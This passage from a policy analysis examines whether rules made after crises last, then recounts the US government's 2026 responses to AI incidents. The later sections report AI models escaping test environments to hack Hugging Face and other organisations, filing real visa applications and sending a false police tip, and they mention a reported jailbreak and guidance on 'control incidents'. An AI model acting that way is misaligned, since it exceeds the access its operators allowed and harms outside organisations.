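| Equifax, 2017 | Data on 147 million people | Made credit freezes free | Legal settlement |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | More than a million American deaths | Restricted some research funding abroad | Federal funding conditions |

These six cases were chosen because they are well known and make useful contrasts, so the share that led to a substantial law, two of six, can't be used as a base rate for disasters in general. They can show that a supposed condition for new law is not enough on its own, or that Congress can pass a law without it.

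Visible victims help an event get attention, but they do not guarantee a new law. The Equifax breach had none. Sandy Hook and *Deepwater Horizon* had many, yet Congress rejected wider background checks after Sandy Hook and passed no major drilling safety law after *Deepwater Horizon*. Nobody died in the *Exxon Valdez* grounding, but pictures of oil-covered birds and otters may have drawn attention in the same way.

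There was no **agreement about the cause** of COVID-19, which probably weakened the case for laboratory rules. But almost everyone agreed about what had gone wrong at Equifax. After Uvalde, the parties disagreed about whether guns or mental illness were the main problem, and the act passed partly because it funded measures to address both. Dodd-Frank also passed despite a dispute over causes, but it needed a large majority.

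The *Exxon Valdez* case best supports the importance of having **a proposal ready**, since Congress had worked on the law for years before the spill. After Sandy Hook, legislators had a text on background checks within four months, and the idea was familiar and had wide public support, but they lacked the votes to pass it. Congress did not pass a substantial law made up of entirely new ideas in any of the six cases, so preparation may be close to necessary, though it is clearly not sufficient.

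**Weak or divided opposition from industry** fits both oil spills, and it fits both shootings if the gun lobby takes the place of an industry. It fits privacy law less well. In September 2019 the heads of 51 large companies, including Amazon and IBM, asked Congress for a federal privacy law. They wanted it to override state laws, which was one of the points on which Congress was stuck. Companies can support a law in principle and still disagree with its sponsors about the most important provisions.

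The oil spills also suggest that **low polarisation** makes legislation easier. But Congress passed the Uvalde law, on one of the most partisan subjects in American politics, after its sponsors narrowed it. The privacy bill stalled despite that near-unanimous committee vote when members split on lines other than party, such as whether their own state already had a strong law.

Binding rules came quickly after *Deepwater Horizon*, as they had after Three Mile Island, mainly because an agency had the power to issue them. That power can also make legislation less likely. When an agency can issue rules within six months, legislators who want to avoid a difficult vote can point to those rules. When no agency has the necessary power, Congress faces the pressure to act, but people harmed by the event get no binding protection if it fails to do so.

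## Do rules made after a crisis last?

Rules made after a crisis often stay on the books for decades, but how strict they remain depends partly on elections held long after the crisis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Transportation Security Administration and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau all still exist in December 2026. However, the nuclear commission is rewriting much of its rulebook on the president's orders, some of the surveillance powers that Congress granted in 2001 have expired, and the consumer bureau has spent much of its time since early 2025 undoing its own work.

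### Nuclear licensing, forty years on

Nuclear licensing remained strict for more than four decades after Three Mile Island. Regulation became stricter still after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, when the NRC ordered American plants to prepare backup equipment for extreme floods and earthquakes. But in January 2019 its commissioners approved a weaker permanent rule than their staff had proposed. Three commissioners, all Republicans, outvoted the other two to drop a requirement that owners protect this equipment against the larger floods and earthquakes predicted in newer studies.

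By then, politicians in both parties had begun to see slow licensing as an obstacle to clean and plentiful electricity. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, passed the Senate 88 to 2. It lowered the fees for companies seeking to license advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

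President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC at most eighteen months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order also told the agency to overhaul its regulations and refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. The order risks bringing back the preoccupation with licensing that the Kemeny Commission criticised after Three Mile Island.

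The NRC finished its first major change to reactor regulations under the order in October 2026. Applicants can now use test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must still show that their own design meets the NRC's requirements (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Larger changes were still proposals. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposed rewrite of the licensing rules, published that summer. A September proposal covered existing plants as well as new applicants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent committee of reactor safety experts to novel designs and significant safety issues. The NRC could limit what the committee reviews, but it would need Congress to abolish the committee, because the Atomic Energy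 Act established it.

Commercial reactors still need the NRC's permission to run, so the core of the regime is intact. It is too early to know whether faster reviews will make reactors less safe.

### Airport screening and surveillance

The TSA has proved harder to shrink than the surveillance powers created the same autumn. Airports have been able to apply for private screeners for two decades, but only about twenty of more than 400 use them, and the TSA supervises those screeners too. Even small rules are hard to relax. In March 2013 the TSA announced that passengers could carry small pocket knives again, since reinforced cockpit doors had made another hijacking with knives unlikely. Flight attendants, airlines and many members of Congress objected, and the agency dropped the plan three months later. It stopped making most passengers take off their shoes only in July 2025, more than twenty-three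 years after a man tried to light a bomb in his shoe on a flight to Miami.

The TSA's longevity is poor evidence that its screening works. In 2015, according to leaked results, undercover government testers got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The secretary of homeland security reassigned the agency's acting head, but screening continued.

Surveillance powers were easier to lose because some had expiry dates. In 2006 Congress made most of the temporary parts of the PATRIOT Act permanent but kept expiry dates on roving wiretaps and on the power to demand business records. The "lone wolf" provision, which Congress added in 2004, also had an expiry date. It allowed surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects without evidence tying them to a foreign government or group (Liu 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*).

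All three lapsed for a day in 2015, while Congress argued over the mass collection of telephone records that leaks had revealed two years earlier. Congress then renewed them with new limits. The EFF, a digital rights group, notes that intelligence agencies reported no disruption from the lapse, which may have made the next deadline less frightening.

The three powers expired again on 15 March 2020, with little public notice, because Congress was busy with the pandemic (*Government FISA Authorities Sunset*, 2020). The Senate passed a renewal by 80 to 16 in May (*House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27*, JD Supra), but Trump threatened a veto and House leaders withdrew the bill. Under a clause that the Justice Department quoted in a letter to two senators, the affected passages reverted to their wording of 25 October 2001, the day before President Bush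 signed the PATRIOT Act. Investigators could still use the expired powers in cases that had begun before the deadline.

FPRI's *FISA Renewal Controversy* (2019) points out that none of the three powers authorised a whole collection programme. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does, so its expiry matters more. Congress added it in 2008, after Bush had begun surveillance without court orders in response to the September 11 attacks. It requires American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans.

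Section 702 lapsed in June 2026. Trump's choice of Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies had turned Democrats against an extension, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. Collection continues because a court had already approved it for a year. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives 17 March 2027 as the last day. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before control of Congress changes in January. Baratta (2026) argues in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to put the renewal in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

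### Finance: a threshold, a bank failure and a weakened bureau

The law that loosened Dodd-Frank in May 2018 passed 67 to 31 in the Senate and 258 to 159 in the House, with more votes in each chamber than Dodd-Frank had received. It raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest rules from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply many of those rules to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but in 2019 it chose lighter rules for most of these banks.

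Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Its chief executive had lobbied Congress for a higher threshold. In March 2023 the bank revealed heavy losses on bonds, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day, and it failed. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, and also found that the 2018 law and the lighter rules had weakened standards. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold more assets that it could sell quickly. Those rules might still not have saved it, because recent stress tests had mostly assumed falling interest rates, and the bank's losses came from rising ones.

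Two more large banks failed that spring, but Congress did not restore the old threshold. In July 2023 regulators proposed raising capital requirements for the biggest banks by about 19%. The banks campaigned against the plan, partly through television advertisements. By September 2024 regulators were discussing an increase of 9%, and they had adopted neither version when Trump returned to office. Regulators had contained this second shock within weeks by protecting depositors, and it was not enough to reverse the loosening.

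The consumer bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve protected it from annual budget fights in Congress, but not from a hostile president. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss its director at will. In February 2025 Trump's acting director told staff to stop most of their work. That July, Congress cut the ceiling on the bureau's funding by almost half through a budget law, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

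The administration also tried to dismiss up to 90% of the bureau's staff. A later plan would have cut about two-thirds, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026), or about half of those remaining, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*. In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let the plan take effect immediately. In July, under an agreement between the bureau and its union, a judge froze mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

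Trump's nominee to lead the CFPB is Brian Johnson, a deputy director of the bureau during Trump's first term. Sweet (2026), in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*, called the bureau largely inoperable. The Senate Banking Committee approved Johnson on a party-line vote in September (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). In early December the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson* (2026), was still asking senators to confirm him. The freeze on layoffs ends once the Senate confirms him.

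### Does regulation move in cycles?

John Coffee predicts much of this with his "Regulatory Sine Curve", in which laws passed after a crisis start strict and then erode as the industry regains its influence. He calls preventing systemic risk (the danger that one failure brings down the whole financial system) a "political orphan". Even groups that normally speak for investors may oppose it, because safer banks might lend less and support fewer jobs.

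Coffee (2018) judged that American financial policy had moved almost entirely towards deregulation since 2012, two years after Dodd-Frank. Congress had just rolled back some of the act's provisions, including stress testing, which he thought might have been the most useful. However, the largest banks still take stress tests and file living wills, and standardised swaps still go through clearing houses. Financial regulation has returned only part of the way to the rules of 2007.

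The cycle fits the other regimes less well. Nuclear licensing stayed strict for far longer, perhaps because utilities had stopped ordering reactors and had little reason to fight for easier licences. Pressure to loosen it grew when companies wanted to build again. Airport screening has barely loosened. The surveillance powers shrank because of leaks, missed deadlines and quarrels with the president, and no industry led the effort. The model also gives no dates, so forecasters can't use it to predict whether a crisis law will stay strict for two years or forty.

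### What keeps a rule in place

An agency with a budget and permanent staff can keep enforcing its rules after the public has lost interest. Congress normally has to pass a law to close it, which usually takes sixty votes in the Senate. In June 2017 the House passed a bill to replace large parts of Dodd-Frank, but no Democrat voted for it and the Senate never took it up. A narrower bill became law in 2018 because seventeen members of the Senate Democratic caucus supported it.

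Companies may also stop fighting a rule after they have paid to comply. A utility that has installed new instruments gains little if the NRC drops the requirement, though a company designing a new reactor might gain a lot. Other firms benefit from the rules. Clearing houses earn fees on swaps that must be cleared under Dodd-Frank, and airlines no longer have to run security checkpoints. Officials are cautious too, as the argument over pocket knives showed, because they would get little credit for shorter queues but heavy blame for an attack.

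Many rules weaken without any vote in Congress. Dodd-Frank left agencies almost 400 rules to write, and five years later they had finished less than two-thirds of them. Few voters follow the wording of such rules, but the affected companies do, and they can pay lawyers to argue over every draft. One provision required regulators to limit bankers' bonuses that encourage excessive risk. They proposed a rule in 2011, 2016 and, partly, 2024, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

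Even a popular government function can run short of money. The Intercept reported that during a partial government shutdown in March 2026, hundreds of TSA staff quit or worked without pay, and Trump sent immigration agents to airports. The TSA kept its legal powers but had fewer people to use them.

### How easily can a later government undo each kind of rule?

| Instrument | What it takes to undo it | Example |
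|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A decision by the company | Utilities have kept up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations since founding it in 1979, with the NRC behind it |
| Executive order | A later president's signature | Biden's AI order lasted less than fifteen months |
| Agency rule | Normally a new rule after public comment, or a vote of Congress soon after adoption | The NRC took almost seven months in 2026 to propose and finish one change |
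| Statute | A new law, usually with sixty Senate votes | Congress raised Dodd-Frank's threshold after almost eight years |

Biden's AI order of October 2023 shows how little protection an executive order gives a rule. No disaster had prompted the order, but it contained a binding constraint. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government their plans, their safeguards against theft of the model, and their safety test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

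In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly. Republicans had already promised in their platform to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his AI policy. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test models, continued under a new name, with more emphasis on American competitiveness in its mission.

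Finishing the rule might not have saved the reporting duty. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority in both chambers, with the president's signature, and the agency may not issue a similar one without new legislation. In October 2017 the Senate used this procedure to cancel a consumer bureau rule on arbitration, with Vice President Mike Pence breaking a 50–50 tie. Congress could have cancelled a reporting rule completed in the last months of 2024 in the same way, since Republicans controlled both chambers from January. A statute would have been much harder to repeal, though the new administration could still have enforced it weakly.

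### Adoption and survival

Officials already in office adopted the rules that followed Three Mile Island and the first laws that followed September 11. Later changes in who held office strongly affected how strict some crisis rules stayed. The 2018 banking law, the 2025 nuclear order and the cuts at the consumer bureau all followed a change of president. The ADVANCE Act and the 2015 limits on surveillance did not, so elections are not the only reason crisis rules change. Elections matter most where the parties disagree about whether a regulator should exist, as they do about the consumer bureau.

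Legislators can reduce this dependence on friendly governments. Dodd-Frank lets state attorneys general enforce some consumer protections themselves, so companies may still face lawsuits when the federal bureau is idle. An AI law could give states a similar power over frontier developers. Without it, a licensing law passed in the months after an AI incident could remain law but go unenforced if a later president left the licensing office without a director, money or staff.

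## What did the White House do after the AI incidents of 2026?

Between April and December 2026, President Trump's administration responded to a series of AI incidents and warnings with an executive order, an export restriction on one company's models, an unpublished testing framework, a signed accord and a task force. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and began the year opposed to AI regulation. The midterm elections were not until November, so most of the year is a fair test of whether shocks can make an unwilling government act. More than once, they led the administration to act within weeks, but everything it adopted was voluntary except the export restriction, which lasted eighteen days.

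| When | Trigger | Response | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | Executive Order 14409, 2 June | No |
| June | Report of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 | Export licence requirement, 12 to 30 June | Yes, for one company |
| July | OpenAI models under test break into Hugging Face | Testing framework in early August, already due | No |
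| September | More incidents, a resignation and staff warnings | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September | No |
| October | Anthropic discloses unintended actions on government sites | Demand for immediate disclosure, then voluntary guidance | Unclear for the demand |
| December | No single incident | Deadlines for the accord's promises | No |

### A dangerous ability and no victims

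In April Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said its hacking ability made it too dangerous to release publicly. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The trigger was a demonstrated capability that had harmed no one. The news also came from Anthropic itself, which might gain from seeming powerful. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that some people saw the release as a publicity stunt.

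By Birkland's definition, a focusing event only has to reveal the possibility of future harm, so Mythos can count as one. But officials had nobody to punish and no damage to repair, so the natural remedy was to examine such models earlier.

In May several large technology companies agreed to give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, would assess the models' risks. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that officials were not blocking releases, though their reviews might influence how and when new models came out.

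The administration was also drafting a much stronger order. According to The Next Web, the draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release and gave the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing ceremony over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Tech Jacks Solutions, citing CBS News and Axios, says that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks reportedly lobbied him against it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted a 14-day review. The White House did not confirm either report.

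Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how it works. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities. A model that meets the tests' threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and may help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who also get early access. The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse for companies to share information about software flaws and fix them.

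Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called even this a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach, and reported that Mythos had partly inspired the abandoned draft. The administration denied that much had changed. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House said the government was not overseeing AI models, because "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

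The Mythos announcement best explains why Trump signed any order at all, but it can't explain why the review shrank from 90 compulsory days to 30 voluntary ones in under two weeks. Lobbying and Trump's own worry about losing a technological lead probably explain that change. Another law firm, Pillsbury, says the administration reportedly edited the text in response to industry concerns. National security officials clearly had influence too, since the order put the NSA and CISA at the centre of the testing. There is little sign of electoral pressure at this stage, and few voters would notice a classified test of cyber abilities.

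Not all of the industry opposed binding rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that in the week of the order, OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Companies may reasonably prefer a law they helped write to an order that officials can reinterpret, and events over the next three weeks gave them a reason for that preference.

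### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards meant to stop it from carrying out hacking tasks. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its more capable relative, Mythos 5, without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

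The government gave no public reason. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the decision followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models could do the same and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

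Officials described the episode differently. According to the Atlantic Council, one told Politico anonymously that the government had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House first.

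An earlier dispute between the government and Anthropic makes the motive for the order harder to judge. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the company had sued. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. A reported security flaw prompted the order, but the government might have handled the same flaw informally if it had been in the model of a company with which it had better relations.

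Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and it limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Fable 5 was back online on 1 July.

The letter was a binding constraint on a frontier developer, and officials already in office imposed it ten days after an order that disclaimed any intention to license models. They did not need an election or a new statute, and nobody had been hurt. But the letter applied to only one company, and Lutnick, who had issued it, could withdraw it just as easily.

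OpenAI also limited access to a new model, GPT-5.6, which it previewed to a small group of partners on 26 June. It said it was doing so at the government's request, and Altman said publicly that he had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release.

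### The break-in at Hugging Face

About a week later, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into it. On 21 July OpenAI said that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their abilities in an isolated environment. The models reached the open internet and targeted Hugging Face because it might hold material that would help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026).

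The harm reported at the time was the intrusion and the work of detecting and tracing it. ABC News mentions no injuries. OpenAI still called it an unprecedented cyber incident, and unlike the Mythos announcement, it was an actual attack on a company.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also wrote to the Treasury secretary on 5 August, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). He noted that several days had passed before anyone identified OpenAI's model as the intruder, and that Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had inadvertently accessed three organisations' systems.

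The White House finished its testing framework in the same weeks, but would almost certainly have done so without the break-in. Trump's June order had already set a deadline of 1 August, and on 3 August officials said they had met it.

The framework's requirements are only partly known because the White House chose not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the text, reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though it does not clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. News reports differ on whether the companies accepted the framework. Fortune (2026) says those at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement,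 while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the White House announced no agreements.

The framework was also poorly suited to the incident that had just occurred. It provides for the government to examine a model shortly before release, but the models that entered Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own tests. One had no public release, and the other belonged to a family that the government had just cleared for a broad launch. Deciding that a model is safe to sell does not settle whether its developer can contain it during testing, which was the question Banks raised.

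The summer's one binding measure followed a reported weakness with no known victim, while the break-in at Hugging Face led to no new federal duty. Legal powers explain much of this difference. The Commerce Department already had a statute for restricting exports and used it within days, but no agency had an equally convenient power over accidents inside a company's tests. After Three Mile Island, too, officials acted fastest where they already had authority. Hugging Face also did not ask for regulation, which may have mattered. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident showed that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively".

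### September's warnings and the accord

The incidents continued into September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, and other staff warned about the technology. Trump called AI doom a hoax.

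On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use
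- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord created no legal duty, but its text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The signatories read this differently from the president's adviser, Sacks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the accord only "a start", while Sacks presents it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

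The accord has no regulator behind it, unlike the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which was backed by one that could close reactors. Each company also hires its own auditor.

Parts of the text clearly respond to the summer's incidents. The companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, a promise few people would have thought to include a year earlier. But the companies' interests and Trump's views explain the choice of self-regulation better than the incidents do. Trump's "hoax" remark makes it unlikely that the warnings had changed his mind.

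Electoral pressure is a plausible reason for the signing, which came exactly five weeks before the midterms and gave Republican candidates an answer for voters worried about AI. But the timing is weak evidence by itself. On the same day, Trump launched an AI-powered government website, promised not to "stifle" the technology and ordered agencies to use its new name. A White House mainly trying to calm frightened voters would probably have chosen a less celebratory programme. Bad press was a more immediate problem. The New York Times reported that day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

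### Disclosure, a task force and deadlines

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, to continue the work (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including government ones. In the case that drew most attention, a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, who criticised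 the delay.

The task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the visa applications prompted this demand, the group's first "action". The demand has the clearest link to a single incident of any response that year. The harm was trivial, but it affected a government department, and the new task force needed something to act on. Trump announced the task force five days before Anthropic's disclosure, so he can't have created it in response to that disclosure.

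On 15 October, the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period of work that should end around mid-February 2027. The same day, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report incidents.

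The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance's main distinction is between ordinary cyber incidents, which target a computer system, and "control incidents", in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets around the limits its operator had set. A control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also included near misses and asked companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and investigate root causes.

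A shared record of near misses could matter more than the modest language suggests, since it might have spread the warnings that went unheeded before Three Mile Island. But Hoefer points out that a candid report would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor, so a company that reports voluntarily takes a legal risk that a silent competitor avoids. The task force's first action concerned Anthropic, which had reported the visa applications itself.

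The accord had set no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with the task force, the six companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. By then they will also "aim to have" a board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish any work.

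These deadlines came a month after the midterms, but they look more like the next step of the September accord than a reaction to the result. The task force had already been working for two months, and the companies needed dates for promises they had made before the election.

### Has pre-release review become licensing?

Section 3(c) of Trump's June order, quoted by Ropes & Gray (2026), says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that the administration built a licensing system anyway. In its account, the export controls on Anthropic showed every developer what could happen, two weeks later OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 because of them, and the review became "voluntary" in name only.

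A comparison with a reactor licence shows how far the new arrangement has gone.

| | Licence for a nuclear reactor | Review of a frontier model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | A statute requires it | None |
| Standard | Published regulations | Classified test and unpublished framework |
| Who decides | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The NSA director decides which models are covered; nobody has formal power under the order to approve a release |
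| Going ahead without permission | Illegal | Legal under the order, but export controls may follow |
| Ways to object | Hearings and courts | No published procedure |

The review's legal force comes from outside the order. According to Just Security, Lutnick most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for technologies with both civilian and military uses. The act lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, as the department often does for sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, which is why the order applied to Anthropic's own staff.

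Section 3(c) says only that Section 3 of the order creates no licensing power, so it leaves other statutes unchanged and does not block this route. It is less certain whether the export statute can support so broad an order. Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented, and the Atlantic Council argues that export controls normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, rather than a whole class of users. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court ruled on the question.

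A company that refuses a review therefore breaks no rule in the order, but it takes a serious risk. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. An export restriction amounts to a shutdown for a company that has customers around the world and cannot check their nationality. A company that refuses might also lose government contracts or early access as a trusted partner. RUSI's essay concludes that the state can also compel what a company offers voluntarily.

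The threat would work less well against a developer that could reliably separate American users from foreign ones, and it would do little about an open model that people had already downloaded. Neither of the June cases involved a flat refusal. Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks before releasing Fable 5, which weakens the idea that the ban punished a company for skipping review. If its account is right, cooperating beforehand did not protect it, which is more worrying for other developers than a punishment for skipping review would be.

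Critics object to the secrecy at least as much as to the power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The order also gives no criteria for trusted partners. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it. The Center also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

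Members of both parties have raised concerns, as have think tanks. In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office. At the July hearing, Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he also expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models.

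In the same summer, a government order led Anthropic to take two models offline, and a government request delayed one OpenAI launch by about two weeks. That is enough to make a large American developer of closed models ask the government before it releases anything, and the critics are right about this. But "licensing" is too strong a word, because the system does not set out what companies must do or treat them all alike.

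Some critics would keep the power but set rules for its use. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the government to produce a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a model, and to send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. On the day it switched off its models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Only Congress could create such a process, and until it does, a later president could abandon the whole arrangement or use it far more aggressively without any change in the law.

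## Why did Congress pass no AI law before the 2026 midterms, and what did the election change?

Congress passed no law limiting frontier AI before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Republican leaders in the House did not want one, and the senators negotiating one could not agree on a text. Democrats won both chambers and from January 2027 will decide which bills come to a vote. They will still need Republican support to pass most bills in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes.

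### Three weeks in September

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By then, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, including Jacob Coxon, had publicly warned that their companies' technology could threaten human existence. Members of Congress from both parties responded within days.

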